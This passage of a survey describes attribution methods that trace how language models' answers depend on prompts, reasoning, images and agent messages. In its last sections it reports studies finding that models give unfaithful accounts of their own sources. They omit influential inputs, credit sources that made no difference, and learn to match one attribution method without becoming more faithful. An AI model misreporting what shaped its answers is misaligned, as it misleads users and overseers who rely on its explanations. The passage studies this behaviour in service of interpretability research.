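A graph of individual tokens needs a separate attribution run for every token of the reasoning. Pan and colleagues avoid this in their method, FlashTrace, by explaining many tokens at once. Through attention, token $j$ contributes $\alpha_{ij} v_j$ to token $i$, where the vector $v_j$ is the same for every $i$. Its contribution to a whole group of tokens $S$, with weights $w_i$, is therefore

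$$Z_j = v_j \sum_{i \in S} w_i\,\alpha_{ij}$$

FlashTrace computes each long vector only once. The score of token $j$ is the amount by which the group's combined vector shrinks without $Z_j$.

The first pass explains the answer. The second explains the reasoning, weighting each reasoning token by its score from the first pass. If a share $\rho$ of the first pass's score fell on the reasoning, a prompt token's final score is

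$$s_j = s_j^{(0)} + \rho\, s_j^{(1)}$$

For example, if $\rho$ is 0.9 and a prompt token scores 0.02 in the first pass and 0.30 in the second, its final score is 0.29.

FlashTrace took under 20 seconds to explain a 5,000-token output, while IFR, a related method that explains one token at a time, took over 38 minutes. On chains of four variable assignments, FlashTrace ranked 76% of the decisive tokens among the top tenth of prompt tokens, compared with 25% for IFR and 23% for AttnLRP. When the model had to retrieve eight separate facts, FlashTrace found only 7.5% of the decisive tokens, about the same as AttnLRP.

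The second pass may not be responsible for these gains. Pan and colleagues varied the number of extra passes on MorehopQA, a dataset of multi-step questions. The area under the deletion curve (lower is better) was 0.127 with no extra pass, 0.128 with one and 0.133 with three. IFR scored 0.146, so FlashTrace's lead on this dataset does not come from tracing back through the reasoning. The deletion test also measured the probability of the reasoning and the answer together, while the competing methods had explained only the answer.

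FlashTrace's scores are never negative. *DeltaTrace* (2026) describes a method that allows negative scores, so it can also identify words that oppose the response. It masks the context and passes the resulting change in the response's log-probability back through the network. On a standard attention model, it found 6 to 24 percentage points more of the planted evidence than FlashTrace did. FlowTracer, the method in *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026), traces paths of attention that lead to the answer. It needs an answer in a definite place, so it does not yet cover open-ended text or sequences of tool calls.

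### Evidence in pictures

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, extended path tracing to models that reason about images. Their method, VTRACE, adds up all the paths but multiplies by a factor $\gamma$ for each link, which can be set to make long paths count less:

$$R = \gamma W + \gamma^2 W^2 + \dots = (I - \gamma W)^{-1} - I$$

Here $W$ holds the direct scores, scaled so that the largest is 1. In one picture, the important evidence was an officer's cap, which direct attribution ranked 164th of 176 image patches. Following only the strongest path ranked it 51st, and adding all the paths ranked it 2nd, because its influence had passed through many words of the reasoning, such as "wearing" and "badge".

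Words also tend to score higher than image patches when a method scores them together. VTRACE corrects this by measuring how much the response's log-probability falls when the image, the text or both are masked, then splitting the combined fall between image and text using Shapley values. If masking the image lowers the log-probability by 2, masking the text lowers it by 6 and masking both lowers it by 10, the image's share is (2 + 10 − 6)/2 = 3 and the text's is 7. VTRACE then rescales the patch scores to make up 30% of the total.

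On MMStar, one of six visual benchmarks, the area under the deletion curve was 0.180 for VTRACE and 0.204 for FlashTrace, the next best. This test could favour VTRACE because the correction relies on masking, much as the test does. But VTRACE also led when Yuan and colleagues removed only image patches, where the correction does not change the ranking. It scored 0.352, compared with 0.384 for AttnLRP.

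### Conversations with agents

An agent's messages often summarise information from users and tools, so its later claims may depend on that information only through the summaries. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes an airline agent that promises a customer a full refund from travel insurance. The agent based this promise on an earlier message in which it decided that the customer was eligible, and it based that decision on the customer's health problem and an insurance entry in the booking. Direct attribution gives the highest score to the confirmation that the flight was cancelled, which contains nothing about eligibility.

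Tokengeist scores each earlier message by its highest-scored sentence, follows up to three messages, and repeats the process for each of them. It stops at messages from the user or the system prompt. When it reaches a tool's result, it jumps to the agent's request for that result, because the model did not write the result. Finally, it removes links weaker than 85% of the strongest one at each message. It outputs a map of which messages depend on which, without a total score for each source, so it doesn't multiply scores along paths.

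Tang and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,970 statements from 685 conversations. The table shows results for the customer-service conversations in TauBench, with Qwen2.5-7B computing the attention scores. "Links" is the F1 for dependencies between messages, and "sources" is the share of original sources found.

| Scores | Links, direct | Links, traced | Sources, direct | Sources, traced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
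| Average attention | 20.6% | 55.0% | 16.0% | 88.5% |
| AT2 (learned attention weights) | 19.1% | 62.8% | 23.3% | 89.3% |
| AttnTrace (attention on random subsets) | 14.8% | 19.6% | 35.5% | 71.4% |
| Text similarity | 10.3% | 14.7% | 39.8% | 76.5% |

Tracing back improves on direct attribution in links partly because direct attribution returns only one step, so it can't reproduce a longer chain. Finding the sources is also easier than it looks, since tracing back with text similarity, which uses nothing from inside the model, still reaches 76.5% of them. Recovering the links is harder, and AT2 and average attention do far better at it than text similarity.

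GPT models marked the correct dependencies, and people checked samples and settled some disagreements, so the benchmark measures agreement with those judgments. GPT-4.1 also wrote the agent's side of the TauBench conversations, so Qwen's scores describe how it relates messages it did not write. When Llama-3.1-8B explained conversations it had generated itself, tracing with average attention still raised the score for links from 32% to 59%.

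Tracing takes about three to four times as long as direct attribution. On TauBench, tracing took about 1.2 seconds per statement with attention scores and 70 seconds with ContextCite, because ContextCite requires 64 ablations at every step.

### Where errors compound

Multiplying scores along a path multiplies their errors too. A method that overestimates every link by 20% overestimates a path of five links by a factor of about 2.5.

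Scores that don't sum to 1 can also become very large, because the number of paths grows quickly. Suppose a prompt token and ten reasoning tokens each pass a weight of 0.5 to every later token. The direct link from the prompt token to the answer is 0.5, but all the paths add up to 29. Walker and Ewetz saw this growth in an example with CAGE's rescaling switched off. When they also kept negative scores, the signs flipped repeatedly and important prompt sentences lost their influence. With leave-one-out scores on Qwen 3 8B, the area under the deletion curve was 0.186 with both of CAGE's rules and 0.214 with neither.

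Discarding negative scores hides evidence that counted against a step. Making each row sum to 1 leaves no share for what the model learned in training, so a sentence such as "Let me think about this" passes on its full weight even if the model would have written it after any prompt.

A path can also connect two unrelated effects. Suppose the prompt calls Oslo lovely, and the model writes "Ben lives in lovely Oslo" before it answers "Oslo". The praise affected the sentence, and the sentence affected the answer, so the praise gets a positive score even though removing it would not change the answer. The risk is greater when a method treats whole sentences or messages as single units.

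The most direct way to check whether an answer depends on a passage is to remove the passage from the prompt, let the model reason again and see whether the answer changes. The deletion tests in CAGE, FlashTrace and VTRACE instead keep the original response and measure how much less likely it becomes after the deletion, so they can't show whether the model would have reached the same answer through different reasoning.

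### Reading the reasoning

It would be simpler to read the reasoning and pick out the steps that matter. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested how well this works. They cut off a model's reasoning after each step, had the model finish it 50 times and recorded how often it reached its original answer. If $c$ is the text so far and $a$ the next step, the importance of the step is

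$$P(\text{same answer} \mid c, a) - P(\text{same answer} \mid c)$$

In one geometry problem, the model's reasoning included two checks for mistakes that look equally important in the text. One had no effect on the probability of the final answer, while the other found a sign error and raised that probability from 52% to 94%.

Du and colleagues asked language models to identify the steps that changed this probability by more than 10 percentage points. Capable models beat a baseline set by how common such steps are, but fell well short of the best result possible given the measurement noise. Training a model on the measured values helped a lot when the reasoning had led to a wrong answer, but much less when the answer was correct.

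This measure compares a step with whatever the model would otherwise have written. If a model always works out that 17 × 3 = 51 at a certain point, the step has an importance of zero, even though everything after it uses the result. A path method could correctly trace the prompt's influence through that step. This distinction also affects another of the paper's findings. The correct answer was more likely than not from the first step onwards in 24% of Qwen3-1.7B's responses with thinking mode off, and in 61% with it on. Du and colleagues conclude that the model has effectively solved these problems before it starts to write. But each of the 50 runs included the rest of the reasoning, so the model may still have needed to write it out.

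### Asking the model

A user can also ask the model to explain its answer. Admoni and colleagues sampled five explanations for each answer and found that explanations tend to draw on different input words than the answers do. For Llama-3.1-8B on one dataset, the rank correlation between the explanation's LIME scores and the answer's averaged 0.32 for the best of the five explanations and 0.05 for the worst. The correlation was about the same for right and wrong answers, so a correct answer doesn't indicate that its explanation can be trusted.

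They then trained the models to prefer the explanations that agreed best with the answers. Agreement improved, even on other datasets, and accuracy did not fall. However, the improvement did not transfer between attribution methods. The models had learned to match one method's scores, which does not show that their explanations had become more faithful.

Zhou and colleagues check a model's own account of its sources by withholding a piece of information and running the model again. The model generates new reasoning in every run, so the test also captures the influence that information has through the reasoning.

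A model makes an omission error when it fails to name an influential source, and a false attribution when it credits one that made no difference. Most of the tested frontier models omitted more than half of the influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.5 named more of them, but also made false attributions.

The CREDIT training method corrects the line in which the model names its sources, using examples with user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and answers from another AI. It reduced the average of the two error rates from 51% to 14% for Qwen3-8B. Training on randomly shuffled labels left the model at chance, so the improvement came from more than learning the format of the line.

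Training the model to admit the influence in its reasoning did not work as well. After this training, influential suggestions could be distinguished from others with a balanced accuracy of 0.74 from the reasoning, but accuracy from the final answer stayed at chance (0.50), so a user who sees only the answer could not tell whether a suggestion had influenced it.

After CREDIT training, Qwen3-8B was still wrong in 339 of 2,121 cases across six types of information. In most of these errors, it failed to distinguish a source that agreed with the answer from one that had changed it. This resembles citing an on-topic document after answering from memory. Training on user suggestions alone made the model worse at reporting other types of information. The line the model is trained to write identifies only a source, such as a retrieved passage, so finding the decisive words within that source still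 requires attribution scores or further ablations.
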